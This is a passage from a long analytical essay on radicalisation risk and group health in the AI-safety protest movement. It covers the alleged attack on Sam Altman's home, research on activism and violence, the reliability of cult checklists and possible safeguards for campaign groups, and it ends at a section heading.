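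He faces two federal charges, over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May and that a judge later refused him bail. On 8 July the state court scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No later ruling or verdict in either case seems to be public as of early December 2026.

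His lawyers say he was experiencing acute psychosis. They describe him as a community college student with a job at a pizzeria and no criminal record, who had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. The court heard in July that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment in place of prosecution, though his lawyers were not asking for it at the time. The prosecution says he planned the attack for weeks, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but refused bail, giving priority to public safety. Neither account has yet been tested at trial.

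In the summer, it was also still unclear whether he had acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf. She may have had nothing to do with the attack.

Reporters soon found that he had used PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He had never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI condemned the attack and banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, which is routine after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might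 need them.

His language had become more urgent over time, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Plenty of people have written much the same when asking others to sign a petition, though his message looks ominous in hindsight. In September 2026, PauseAI's own chief executive told supporters they had to act within days when he wanted them to phone journalists.

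He also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast about AI, according to Duffy. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of a health insurance company. Some months before the attack, he joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

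### How people come to accept violence

Radicalisation is movement toward accepting or using violence for a cause. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe it with two pyramids, one for opinions and one for actions. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about the cause to people who sympathise with it, then people who think violence for it is justified, and finally a few who feel personally obliged to use violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing to activists who obey the law, then radicals who break it, and finally terrorists who attack civilians.

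People can skip levels, and they can move up one pyramid without moving up the other. Most people who think violence is justified never commit any. Some people join a violent group because their friends are in it and adopt its opinions afterwards.

In this scheme, Kirchner moved up the action pyramid one level at a time, from legal protests to blockades, while still advocating nonviolence. If the allegations against Moreno-Gama are true, he went almost directly from posting messages to attempted murder. Because the scheme allows people to skip any level, it can describe nearly anyone, which makes it more useful for sorting cases than for predicting them.

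Arie Kruglanski, another psychologist, tries to explain why people turn to violence. In his account, everyone wants to matter, and humiliation or the prospect of glory can make that desire overwhelming. Violence becomes likely when a person also believes that it earns respect and belongs to a group that shares this belief. In 2017 Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski tested this on the records of nearly 1,500 people who had committed ideological crimes in the United States. Those who had suffered setbacks at work or in relationships, or who knew other radicals, were more likely than the others to have used violence.

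Kirchner's last weeks in Stop AI fit the idea of lost significance well. He had helped found the group, and within a month he lost an election, or at least saw an ally lose the group's leadership. He also lost an argument over its message, and then his membership. But his circle rejected violence, and as far as anyone knows he belonged to no other circle. Applying the idea to Moreno-Gama is almost entirely guesswork. Setbacks are also very easy to find once someone is under suspicion, because most people have had some.

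The wish to matter is not dangerous in itself. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*, describes "young disillusioned men and women" giving up careers to join the campaign. By Kruglanski's reasoning, a group that respects people for patient, lawful work could also satisfy the need to matter.

The sociologist Donatella della Porta studied groups more than individuals. Her subjects were left-wing militants in Italy and West Germany, where small groups broke away from large protest movements in the 1970s. Clashes with the police and competition with rival groups made some of them more violent. Those that went underground then lost touch with anyone who might have contradicted them. They spent more and more effort avoiding arrest, and their view of the world moved further and further from that of their former allies.

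Stop AI did break away from a larger movement over tactics, and its members faced repeated arrests. Techdirt cites a report that it had only four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. But unlike della Porta's militants, it announced its protests on a public events page, sent out press releases and called the police about one of its own founders. Kirchner may have become isolated in the way della Porta describes only after the group expelled him, and in the experiments on identity fusion, exclusion made strongly bonded people more willing to endorse extreme action. This suggests that the days after an expulsion are dangerous, though not that Stop AI should have kept a man who had allegedly beaten its leader. The group seems to have sensed the danger, since its public statement addressed him directly and said that its members cared about him.

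| | Kirchner | Moreno-Gama |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful protest | Organised protests from at least early 2024 | None known, only online messages |
| Peaceful lawbreaking | Blockades of OpenAI | None known |
| Acceptance of violence | Hall says he gave up on nonviolence | Prosecutors say he wrote in favour of killing executives |
| A felt duty to use violence | Unknown | Unknown |
| Loss of standing | Lost arguments, influence and membership | Unknown |
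| People who encouraged violence | None known | Unknown |
| A small, isolated group | Small but not secretive | No group known |
| Mental health | Friends' impressions only | A diagnosis, whose part in the alleged attack is disputed |

The last row may matter most. In 2014 Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert published a study of 119 people who had carried out or planned terrorist acts alone. About a third had a known history of mental illness. In nearly two-thirds of cases, family or friends had known what the person intended.

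Illness and ideas can also interact. Jessica Taylor's delusion that she could destroy the world with her thoughts grew out of warnings she had heard at work. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, fear of AI may have helped cause the episode, or it may have only shaped the content of one that would have happened anyway. The public record does not show which.

### Whether peaceful activism leads to violence

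Some people think activism leads members from leaflets to blockades to bombs, while others think it gives angry people an alternative to violence. Moskalenko and McCauley published the Activism and Radicalism Intention Scale in 2009 to investigate this. Half of its questions ask about lawful action, such as whether people would give money to an organisation that fights for their group's rights, or travel an hour to a rally. The other half ask, for example, whether they would keep supporting the organisation if it sometimes broke the law or used violence.

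The researchers gave versions of the questions to students in the United States and Ukraine and to other American adults. People who were more willing to take lawful action tended to be somewhat more willing to take unlawful action too, but the answers formed two distinct scales, and many people scored high on activism and low on radicalism. In later surveys of American students and prisoners, Tomislav Pavlović, Moskalenko and McCauley found two kinds of activists, those willing to take only lawful action and those also willing to break the law.

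This counts against the idea that activism moves everyone from peaceful to radical action. It doesn't show that activism never does so, because the surveys questioned people only once, and someone with a taste for confrontation might have had it before joining. The scale also measures what people say they would do, and its radicalism questions cover a wide range of actions. A Stop AI member who supports sitting down in a doorway would score higher on radicalism without wishing harm to anyone. Nobody seems to have given the scale to AI campaigners.

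Kirchner was an activist for well over a year before, according to his colleagues, he renounced nonviolence. Moreno-Gama, by contrast, read activists' messages but apparently never did any activism, so his motivation did not build up gradually through protest.

### The dispute over doom rhetoric

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and longtime critic of the movement, wrote the Techdirt article after Kirchner disappeared. She argues that talk of imminent extinction makes almost any act look like a small sacrifice, and that someone vulnerable will eventually draw that conclusion. She quotes Kirchner saying on a podcast in October 2024 that his criminal record didn't matter because "we're going to be dead here pretty soon". Kirchner was explaining why he was willing to be arrested, but anyone who thinks this way also has one less reason not to commit worse crimes.

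Her other evidence includes a September 2024 post in which Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". She had asked publicly that December whether Stop AI was creating "the next Unabomber", so her concern is not just hindsight. She is not a neutral observer, and discloses that Stop AI's account had insulted her. After the attack on Altman's home, she told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even if it never calls for violence.

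PauseAI gives nearly the opposite account in its statement on the attack. It argues that without organised, peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests the attack may have been foreseeable because campaigners raised the alarm before building a movement that could put people's anger to political use. But it also points out that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

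The evidence partly supports each side. Moreno-Gama had encountered the warnings without taking part in the activism, so he fits PauseAI's description of an isolated person. But he had also spent two years on a peaceful group's server, which evidently did not protect him. Kirchner had colleagues, work to do and friends who told him to calm down. His colleagues and friends did not prevent the alleged assault, though they did raise the alarm.

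"Doom rhetoric" can mean saying that AI will probably kill everyone, that the people building it are murderers, or that someone should attack them. These statements deserve separate judgement, and campaigners themselves find some rhetoric unacceptable. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, in about his third week, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the laboratories down.

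In 2014 Nathan Kalmoe reported experimental evidence that mild fighting metaphors in political messages increased support for political violence among people who were already aggressive in everyday life, but not among others. This supports Weiss-Blatt's point about vulnerable followers. But the messages used the language of combat rather than warnings of danger, and supporting violence in a survey is much easier than committing it.

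The evidence for the general claim that predictions of doom cause violence is weak. Millions of people have heard from campaigners, Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies that AI may cause extinction, and hardly any have attacked anyone. Such predictions cannot be enough on their own to cause violence, although they could still increase a very small risk of it. Jacob Coxon's resignation in the autumn of 2026 brought the warning to a huge audience. Comparing attacks and threats before and after it could test the claim, but nobody seems to have done this.

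The more limited claim that these ideas influenced whom the attacker chose is much more plausible. If prosecutors have described Moreno-Gama's document correctly, he chose his target because he feared AI, and he used that fear to justify the attack. A person in the same mental state who had been reading about something else might have harmed someone else or nobody.

Weiss-Blatt considers the warnings misleading, but a warning's accuracy doesn't determine whether it pushes an unstable person towards violence. If the danger is real, people need to hear about it, and the useful question is how to warn them without encouraging violence. An alarming message can, for example, include Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that attacking people wouldn't reduce the danger.

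### Inevitability and despair

Companies also talk about AI in ways that may drive people to desperation. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) argues that people can despair when they keep hearing that AI will disrupt their lives and that nothing can stop it. After the attack, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said instead that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. His colleague Jason Wolfe publicly objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers", though Duffy reports that Wolfe viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full.

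Research on protest gives some support to the argument about despair. In 2011 Nicole Tausch and colleagues published studies of Muslims in India, Muslims in Britain, and German students opposed to tuition fees. People who thought their group could achieve something by protesting were more willing to take lawful action and less willing to support violence or other extreme action. Anger was associated mainly with lawful protest, while contempt for the other side was associated with extreme action.

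The studies found only correlations, and none concerned AI. But if hopelessness is part of the problem, "you can't stop this" is a risky message, whether a company says it to investors or an activist says much the same by announcing that almost no time is left. Hall's wish for a more hopeful message may therefore have been sensible as well as popular. The finding on contempt suggests that campaigners may also add to the risk when they call company employees murderers.

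In November 2026 the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network, published Jordyn Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online*. Abrams argues that anti-technology content on social media may draw people towards violence in two ways. Some extremists mainly want to destroy a technology, or industrial society as a whole. Others already belong to a violent movement, such as eco-fascism, and use anger about AI to recruit. Abrams accepts that many of the underlying grievances are legitimate.

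The analysis also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. People who fear technology may be more willing to support violence because of that fear, or because they distrust institutions generally. Abrams uses selected examples, which can show how someone could become violent but not how many people do.

PauseAI fits neither of Abrams's categories, since it wants a treaty and lets its volunteers use computers. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to confuse groups that campaign for regulation with people who want to destroy technology by force. He also thinks ignoring such groups can breed resentment, and gives the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence in the 19th century after nobody listened to their complaints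 about machines.

### What a violent fringe does to the moderates

The main campaign groups condemned the attack on Altman's home at once. The Future of Life Institute, which funds PauseAI, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Many people online cheered the attack. Transformer noted that the approval came largely from people outside the AI safety world who seemed to resent billionaires more than they feared extinction.

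A movement's extreme wing can help or harm its moderates, which sociologists call a radical flank effect. Doug McAdam, the sociologist who studied Freedom Summer, told Duffy that radical outbursts can make moderates more credible and that the movement was gaining leverage even as people criticised its fringe. He was speaking from his knowledge of history and had not studied this case.

The best experimental support still comes from Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, who showed nearly 2,800 people descriptions of animal rights and climate groups. Moderate groups gained support even when the other group's tactics included property destruction or violence, but not when the other group only had radical aims. A survey that questioned the same people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in 2022 also found that support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose slightly, from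 about 50% to about 53%. But that protest was a traffic blockade, and some people who read a short description may react quite differently when a real family is in danger.

Evidence from the civil rights era suggests that when some activists become radical or violent, their cause can gain money from sympathisers but lose votes from everybody else. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that donations to moderate Black organisations rose sharply as more radical ones became prominent in the 1960s. But Omar Wasow, in a study published in 2020, estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the presidential election. He also found that non-violent protests had helped the Democrats.

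In 2015 Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock compared mass non-violent campaigns around the world between 1900 and 2006. An armed group on the same side made no consistent direct difference to whether a campaign succeeded, but it tended to reduce participation. Lower participation would be a serious problem for PauseAI, whose strategy depends on numbers.

PauseAI is also unlikely to benefit from the contrast with a violent fringe, because many people can't tell the groups apart. Holly Elmore was on her way to lobby Congress when the attack happened, and when she landed she faced questions about a suspect she had never heard of. Sizemore said some members of Stop AI had become anxious about being associated with the attack. Nobody seems to have measured whether the attack changed support for a pause, though an increase wouldn't justify trying to kill someone.

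### Why two cases do not give a rate

With only two cases, chance alone makes any estimate of the share of activists who are violent very uncertain. If the movement has 5,000 supporters and both men count, the share is 1 in 2,500, but a standard 95% range runs from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 700.

The rate depends even more on whom we count. Kirchner was one of about 19 people in Stop AI, by the figures Techdirt cites, which would make the rate about 5%. Moreno-Gama was not a member of any organization, so the relevant group for him might be everyone who has joined PauseAI's server, or the millions of people who have read that AI could end humanity. With one attacker among millions, the rate is close to zero.

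It is equally unclear which acts to count. Kirchner allegedly assaulted a fellow activist in a quarrel over money and tactics. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note opposing data centres. Such opposition may have nothing to do with fear of extinction. Police also arrested two people over shots at Altman's house within 48 hours of the firebombing, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no link to Moreno-Gama, and their motive is unknown.

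Before the pandemic, American police made about 150 arrests for violent crime per 100,000 people each year, or about 22 arrests in three years among 5,000 average Americans. Two cases of alleged violence would be unremarkable by that standard, but the comparison is limited because most violent crime has nothing to do with politics and attempts to kill a company's chief executive are extremely rare. Many of the movement's supporters also live outside the United States, and nobody has counted how many supporters have been in trouble with the police.

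Both men came to public attention because something had gone wrong. To estimate the rate of threats or violence among activists, researchers would need to decide beforehand which people and acts to count, then follow everyone, including the thousands who only hand out leaflets. They would also need a comparison group of people who are just as afraid of AI but never joined a group.

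## How the risks can be assessed

Someone who wants to know whether a campaign group is harming its members can use one of several existing checklists and questionnaires. Nearly all of them measure how much a group controls people, so they mainly assess risks to autonomy. None were designed for campaign groups, and very little evidence supports some of them.

### Checklists

Steven Hassan, a counsellor and former member of the Unification Church, devised one of the best-known checklists. His BITE model lists ways of controlling behaviour, information, thought and emotions. According to *BITE model* (2023), a summary from his organisation, Freedom of Mind, no group has to use every method, but some are universal, such as deception and making people afraid to leave.

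Hassan tested the model in his doctoral dissertation, *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control* (2021). He turned it into 132 statements, such as "I was dissuaded from having relationships with outsiders", and asked people how often each had been true of their group. He recruited his 1,044 respondents mostly through his own websites and social media accounts and through online forums for ex-members. About 83% had left a high-control group, and only 4% said they still belonged to one. About 71% had grown up in their group, whereas a movement that began in 2023 has no members who grew up in it.

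People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. Hassan found a single factor in their answers rather than four types of control. He named it "authoritarian control", and it accounted for about 35% of the variation. The statement most closely tied to it was "The group's policy was us vs. them", which supporters of almost any campaign against an industry might agree with. Hassan did not test whether the questionnaire distinguishes harmful groups from harmless ones.

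Isaac Bonewits, a neopagan writer, drew up a checklist for assessing cult danger in 1979, in response to what *ABCDEF, gee…*, a post on his website, describes as an uproar over cults. In *The Advanced Bonewits Cult Danger Evaluation Frame* (Bonewits, 1994), users rate a group from 1 to 10 on factors such as the leaders' power over members and how infallible they claim to be. *The Bonewits Cult Danger Scale* (2008) reproduces a later version, which averages 18 ratings. One rating covers how much outside political influence the group has or wants, so any group lobbying for a treaty would score high on it.

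The ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. The International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA, 2008) published one writer's scores for several spiritual groups, which he based mainly on his own experience in them. Another member might have scored them very differently.

A newer online tool from Clearer Thinking uses 15 criteria to produce a "Cult Score" out of 100. The Peoples Temple, in which more than 900 people died in 1978, scores close to the maximum, but it is easy to recognise as a cult without a checklist. Groups like Leverage, where former members disagree, are harder to assess. Janja Lalich is more cautious about her own list in *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups*, telling readers not to treat it as a "cult scale" or a definitive checklist.

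### Scales based on former members' answers

Researchers have put more work into the Group Psychological Abuse Scale. To develop it, Chambers, Langone and colleagues (1994) sent 112 statements to former members of groups they considered cults, and 308 people from 101 groups replied. The researchers kept 28 statements, seven each on compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5 for how well it describes their group, so totals range from 28 to 140. The researchers treated anything above the midpoint of 84 as a sign of abuse. The 308 respondents averaged about 111.

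Three of the statements say that gaining political power, raising money or recruiting members is a major goal of the group. A fourth says that the group considers breaking the law acceptable if it serves the group's interests. Suppose a kind, honest group that practises peaceful civil disobedience scores 5 on these four statements and 1, the best possible score, on the other 24. Its total is

4 × 5 + 24 × 1 = 44,

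which is far below 84. But all four statements belong to the exploitation set, where the group scores

4 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 23.

That is above the set's midpoint of 21 and close to the study's average, so this group would look as exploitative as a typical cult. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that benign movements also seek money, recruits and power, but they count approval of law-breaking as a sign of unethical conduct.

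There is some evidence that the scale can distinguish between groups. In a 1993 thesis that Chambers and colleagues cite, former members of the Cincinnati Church of Christ, which many people called a cult, scored much higher on all four sets than former members of a mainstream Christian student organisation.

Almendros, Carrobles and colleagues (2012), in *Fiabilidad Test-Retest y Validez Diagnóstica*, gave a Spanish version to 101 people who said they had left manipulative groups and 38 who had left other groups. A cut-off score of 81 correctly identified 93 of the 101 and wrongly flagged none of the 38. Fifty of the 101 answered again, on average more than a year later, and their scores had barely changed.

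These are impressive results, but the participants had already decided whether their groups were manipulative. One of the statements is "Mind control is used without conscious consent of members", so the researchers were partly asking the same question twice.

In *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale* (2017), Saldaña, Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues criticised questionnaires that use vague statements or ask about a group's political goals. Their own scale has 31 statements about the respondent's own experiences, covering isolation, control of information, control over personal life, emotional abuse, indoctrination and submission to a single authority.

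The researchers tested the scale on 138 former members of 66 groups. Its scores agreed well with those from the older scale but had no relationship with how distressed people were when surveyed. That may be because the former members had left about twelve years earlier on average, or because nearly all of them reported a lot of abuse. Either way, the scale can't yet show how much control it takes to damage someone's health. Saldaña and colleagues also warn against using it to label a whole group as abusive, because members of the same group can have very different experiences.

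### The trouble with asking people who left

Former members can describe what they lost by leaving, and they no longer have a place in the group to protect. But researchers usually find them through support networks, which contented people have little reason to join. Suppose 100 people have left a group that treated 20 of them badly. If 15 of those 20 join a support network and only 4 of the other 80 do, a researcher who surveys the network will find that 15 of 19 people, or 79%, had a bad experience, when the true figure for everyone who left is 20%.

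Some sociologists also suspect that such networks teach people to exaggerate. Saldaña and colleagues found no sign of this, since people who had contacted cult-awareness organisations reported no more abuse than those who hadn't. But everyone in their sample already considered their group abusive or overly controlling, so the finding doesn't cover people who left on good terms.

Memories can also change. In the Spanish study, 12 people said they had thought a great deal about their time in the group since first answering, and their average score rose from about 109 to 115. They may have come to understand what had happened to them, or they may have reinterpreted ordinary events as abuse, and the scale can't distinguish between the two.

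Current members have the opposite bias, because the unhappiest may have left and those who remain may be afraid to complain. In 1994, Chambers and colleagues called for surveys of current members and of ordinary groups. *Group Psychological Abuse Perpetration* (Saldaña, Antelo and Rodríguez-Carballeira, 2023) had a much better comparison, with 946 victims of abuse and 534 people who were not victims, but all 1,480 were former members.

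### Why most groups that fail a checklist may be harmless

Even a fairly accurate checklist will mostly flag harmless groups if harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 2% of groups are harmful, and that a checklist catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 groups:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 882 | 886 |
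| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged groups, or about 14%, are harmful. A group that fails the checklist is seven times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, which is a good reason to look more closely, but it is still probably harmless.

Nobody knows what percentage of groups are harmful, and that percentage greatly affects how likely a flagged group is to be harmful. If someone uses the same checklist only on groups that have already drawn serious complaints, and 20% of those are harmful, then about 67% of the flagged groups are harmful. Checklists are therefore much more useful for following up a complaint than for screening every group in a movement.

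The Spanish results are also subject to this problem, even though the scale made no false alarms. The comparison group had only 38 people, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 9%. People from manipulative groups also made up 73% of that sample. If only 2% of the people who answered came from harmful groups, and the false alarm rate were 9%, only about 17% of those with high scores would come from one.

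### Questions about conduct

What a group does when someone disagrees, leaves, complains or gets tired is a better guide to its risks than its beliefs or written rules. For example, Leverage's psychological sessions were officially voluntary, but some members felt they had to take part.

| | Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Does the group notice when it is wrong? | Dated predictions, and what the group did when they failed |
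| Judgement | Do members hear good arguments against their views? | Reading lists, invited speakers, and whether critics recognise their own arguments when members describe them |
| Autonomy | Can a member disagree with leaders and keep their role? | The roles, six months later, of everyone who openly disagreed |
| Autonomy | Can a member leave without losing housing or friends? | Leases, visas and pay, and interviews with everyone who left in the past two years |
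| Autonomy | Who handles complaints about founders? | The written procedure, and what happened after the last complaint |
| Health | How many hours do volunteers work? | Two-week diaries that include evenings and messages |
| Health | Can people rest or withdraw from a risky protest? | Time off, sleep, injuries, and private interviews with people who withdrew |

The answers to these questions don't depend on whether AI is dangerous. There is no reason to add them up into a single score, because sleeping well doesn't make up for losing your home if you quit.

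Public information is enough to answer a few of the questions for real groups. Stop AI's members elected a new leader and expelled a founder, so members could challenge its founders. But there seem to be no published figures on how many hours its members work or how many of them live together.

### An invented group of forty people

Suppose a group of 40 people campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Thirty-four are volunteers who each give it about 4 hours a week. The other six are organisers who each work about 62 hours a week, and five of them live in a house that the founder rents. The group's average is 12.7 hours a week, but nobody in it works close to that amount.

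An assessor first looks at the group's judgement. In January the group predicted in writing that Parliament would debate a ban by June. When no debate took place, it admitted its mistake on its website and dropped the petition it had been relying on, which is a good sign.

In March the treasurer questioned the founder's timelines at a meeting, and a week later she lost her post. The founder says the treasurer was late with the accounts. The assessor checks the records and finds that two earlier treasurers were even later and kept the job. The founder's explanation now looks weak, though there may be some other innocent reason.

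Nine people left the group in the past year. Eight were volunteers, and seven of those still meet their friends from it. The ninth was an organiser who had to move out of the house within two weeks and says nobody there has called since. Complaints about the founder go to his brother.

The diaries show that four of the six organisers slept less than six hours a night, and that none had taken a week off in eight months. On a standard questionnaire, three organisers (50%) and five volunteers (15%) reported enough symptoms of depression to need a proper examination. With so few people, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The organisers may also have been depressed before they joined.

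The assessor concludes that the volunteers give little cause for concern. The organisers are in a much worse position because they are overworked and most of them rely for housing on a man they can't safely complain about. The group is good at admitting mistakes about Parliament but may not listen well to doubts about the founder's forecasts.

A single average score would have hidden the differences between volunteers and organisers. If about 15% of respondents were organisers, and every organiser rated the group's control over them at 8 out of 10 while every volunteer rated it at 2, the average would be 2.9.

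The assessor would have to be someone the founder can't dismiss and interview people alone. Even then, anonymity is hard to protect, because if the report quotes "an organiser who moved out", everyone in the group will know who that is.

### Calling opponents a cult

Critics can call a group a cult to avoid engaging with its arguments. For example, they can dismiss PauseAI as a cult without explaining why its proposed treaty is a bad idea. Checklists make this easier by making an insult look like a measurement. *The Advanced Bonewits' Cult Danger Evaluation Frame, V 2.7* (2024), a blog post, remarks that it would be fun to try Bonewits's checklist on the Republican Party. Hassan's dissertation gives "fake news" as an example of loaded language in "the cult of Trump". He may be right about the language, but a person who already dislikes a movement can easily give it a high score on a cult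 checklist.

The label can also make real problems harder to fix. A bad reputation can isolate a group's members, as it did at Leverage, and a leader can dismiss a complaint by pointing out that the group's enemies say the same thing. A specific complaint, such as "The treasurer lost her post a week after she disagreed with the founder", is much harder to dismiss because anyone with access to the minutes can check it.

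Critics should also ask the same questions about organisations they like. Someone who thinks 62-hour weeks are sinister in a campaign group but admirable in a start-up is probably judging the group's cause rather than its working hours.

### Asking AI companies the same questions

AI companies also combine a mission, urgency and loyalty. Several say they exist to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity and believe they are in a race, and their employees often hold shares that could make them rich. Chambers and colleagues wondered in 1994 whether some corporate or academic groups would score high on their scale, and Rodríguez-Carballeira, Saldaña and colleagues point to research on similar behaviour in elite sports teams.

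According to Hassan, Margaret Singer thought that soldiers differed from cult members because they have pay, holidays, contact with their families and a justice system, and can leave without punishment after their tour of duty. Hassan disagrees, and thinks some military training does use mind control. Employees of AI companies have nearly everything on Singer's list, and they can usually find another well-paid job. On most of the questions about autonomy, they are probably much better off than an unpaid organiser living in a founder's house.

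In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

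Many companies pay staff in shares that they lose if they leave early, which is an ordinary incentive to stay. OpenAI's agreements went further: departing employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they kept quiet. The agreements also affected the public's judgement, because nobody outside could tell whether former employees had no concerns or had promised not to voice them. This one practice doesn't make OpenAI a high-demand group, but it would count seriously against any campaign group that did the same.

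### The missing study

The most useful study would follow people from the time they apply to join a campaign group and survey them every six months for about two years, including those who leave. The comparison group would be people who are just as afraid of AI but have never joined. Everyone would answer the same questions about sleep, depression, hours, money and friendships. Members and former members would also report whether they could disagree or take time off, and everyone would write down predictions that researchers could check later.

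Unlike the one-off surveys of activists' wellbeing, this would show who was already distressed before joining and how those who left were doing.

Suppose 40% of the comparison group are distressed after two years, against 30% of those who joined. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If a third drop out, the study would have to start with about 530 in each. If a quarter of PauseAI's roughly 200 monthly applicants agreed to take part, recruiting 530 of them would take about eleven months. Stop AI, with about 19 people by one count, is far too small for a statistical comparison, so researchers would have to interview its members.

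An experiment would give stronger evidence about the first few months. PauseAI could choose at random which applicants to welcome immediately and which to welcome three months later, then compare how the two groups were doing just before the second group joined. A campaign that thinks it has only a year or two left might hate making volunteers wait, but choosing the order at random would cause little extra disruption if it can't reply to all its applicants at once anyway.

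## Safeguards and what they cost

Campaign groups can start protecting their members before that study is done. Researchers have tested some of the obvious safeguards in hospitals, companies and psychology laboratories, but apparently never in a group that campaigns against AI. Other safeguards come from people who watched groups go wrong, especially Ozy Brennan and Oliver Habryka, and are plausible but untested. Most safeguards require a group to give up something, such as time, recruits or control over its message.

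### Protecting judgement

The easiest safeguard is for members to write down what they think before anyone speaks. If a chapter wants to know how likely a bill is to pass, everyone can hand in an anonymous percentage, see the range, hear the reasons and then answer again. Forecasters call this the Delphi method. In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of the experiments on it, Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one.

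Seeing other people's estimates isn't always harmful. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported that it made people's answers to factual questions more alike and increased their confidence, without making the group more accurate. But Joshua Becker and two colleagues found in 2017 that exchanging estimates improved accuracy when everyone had equal influence. When one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's answer whether or not it was right, so a respected leader should speak last.

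Another reason Habryka recommends surveys is that members often have to guess what their group expects of them, and they may guess wrong. In a 2020 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, most of the young married men surveyed in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half of them the true figure. Three to five months later, 16% of those men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. A survey of a campaign group might similarly show that nearly everyone thinks it is fine to skip a protest. But if it shows that most members disapprove, publishing the result will put more pressure on anyone who wants a rest.

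Some groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a member who sincerely held a minority view came up with more and better solutions than groups in which someone only played the part. A companion study found that a role-player could lead people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. An appointed critic may still be better than none, since Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than following an expert's advice alone. But a group that wants the full benefit has to keep members who really disagree and accept longer, less pleasant meetings.

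Brennan advises individuals not to assume something is true because everyone around them believes it. They should check the argument themselves or ask someone outside the group whom nobody in it introduced to them. Brennan also advises trusting an argument less the longer and more abstract it is, particularly if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable or that nothing else matters. If an argument has ten steps, each 90% likely to be right given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is

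0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but 35% is a poor basis for a drastic act.

Brennan also suggests working on things where the outside world shows whether you are succeeding. Some evidence suggests that practice with checkable questions helps. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that about an hour of training in probability made volunteers in a forecasting tournament roughly 10% more accurate. Those questions had clear answers within months, but a campaign to prevent extinction may never find out whether it succeeded. It can still count smaller things, and da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI's emailing tool gave the organisation its first real participation figures. The danger is that a chapter starts treating the count as the goal, when it can send thousands of emails without bringing a treaty any closer.

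### Making it possible to refuse and to leave

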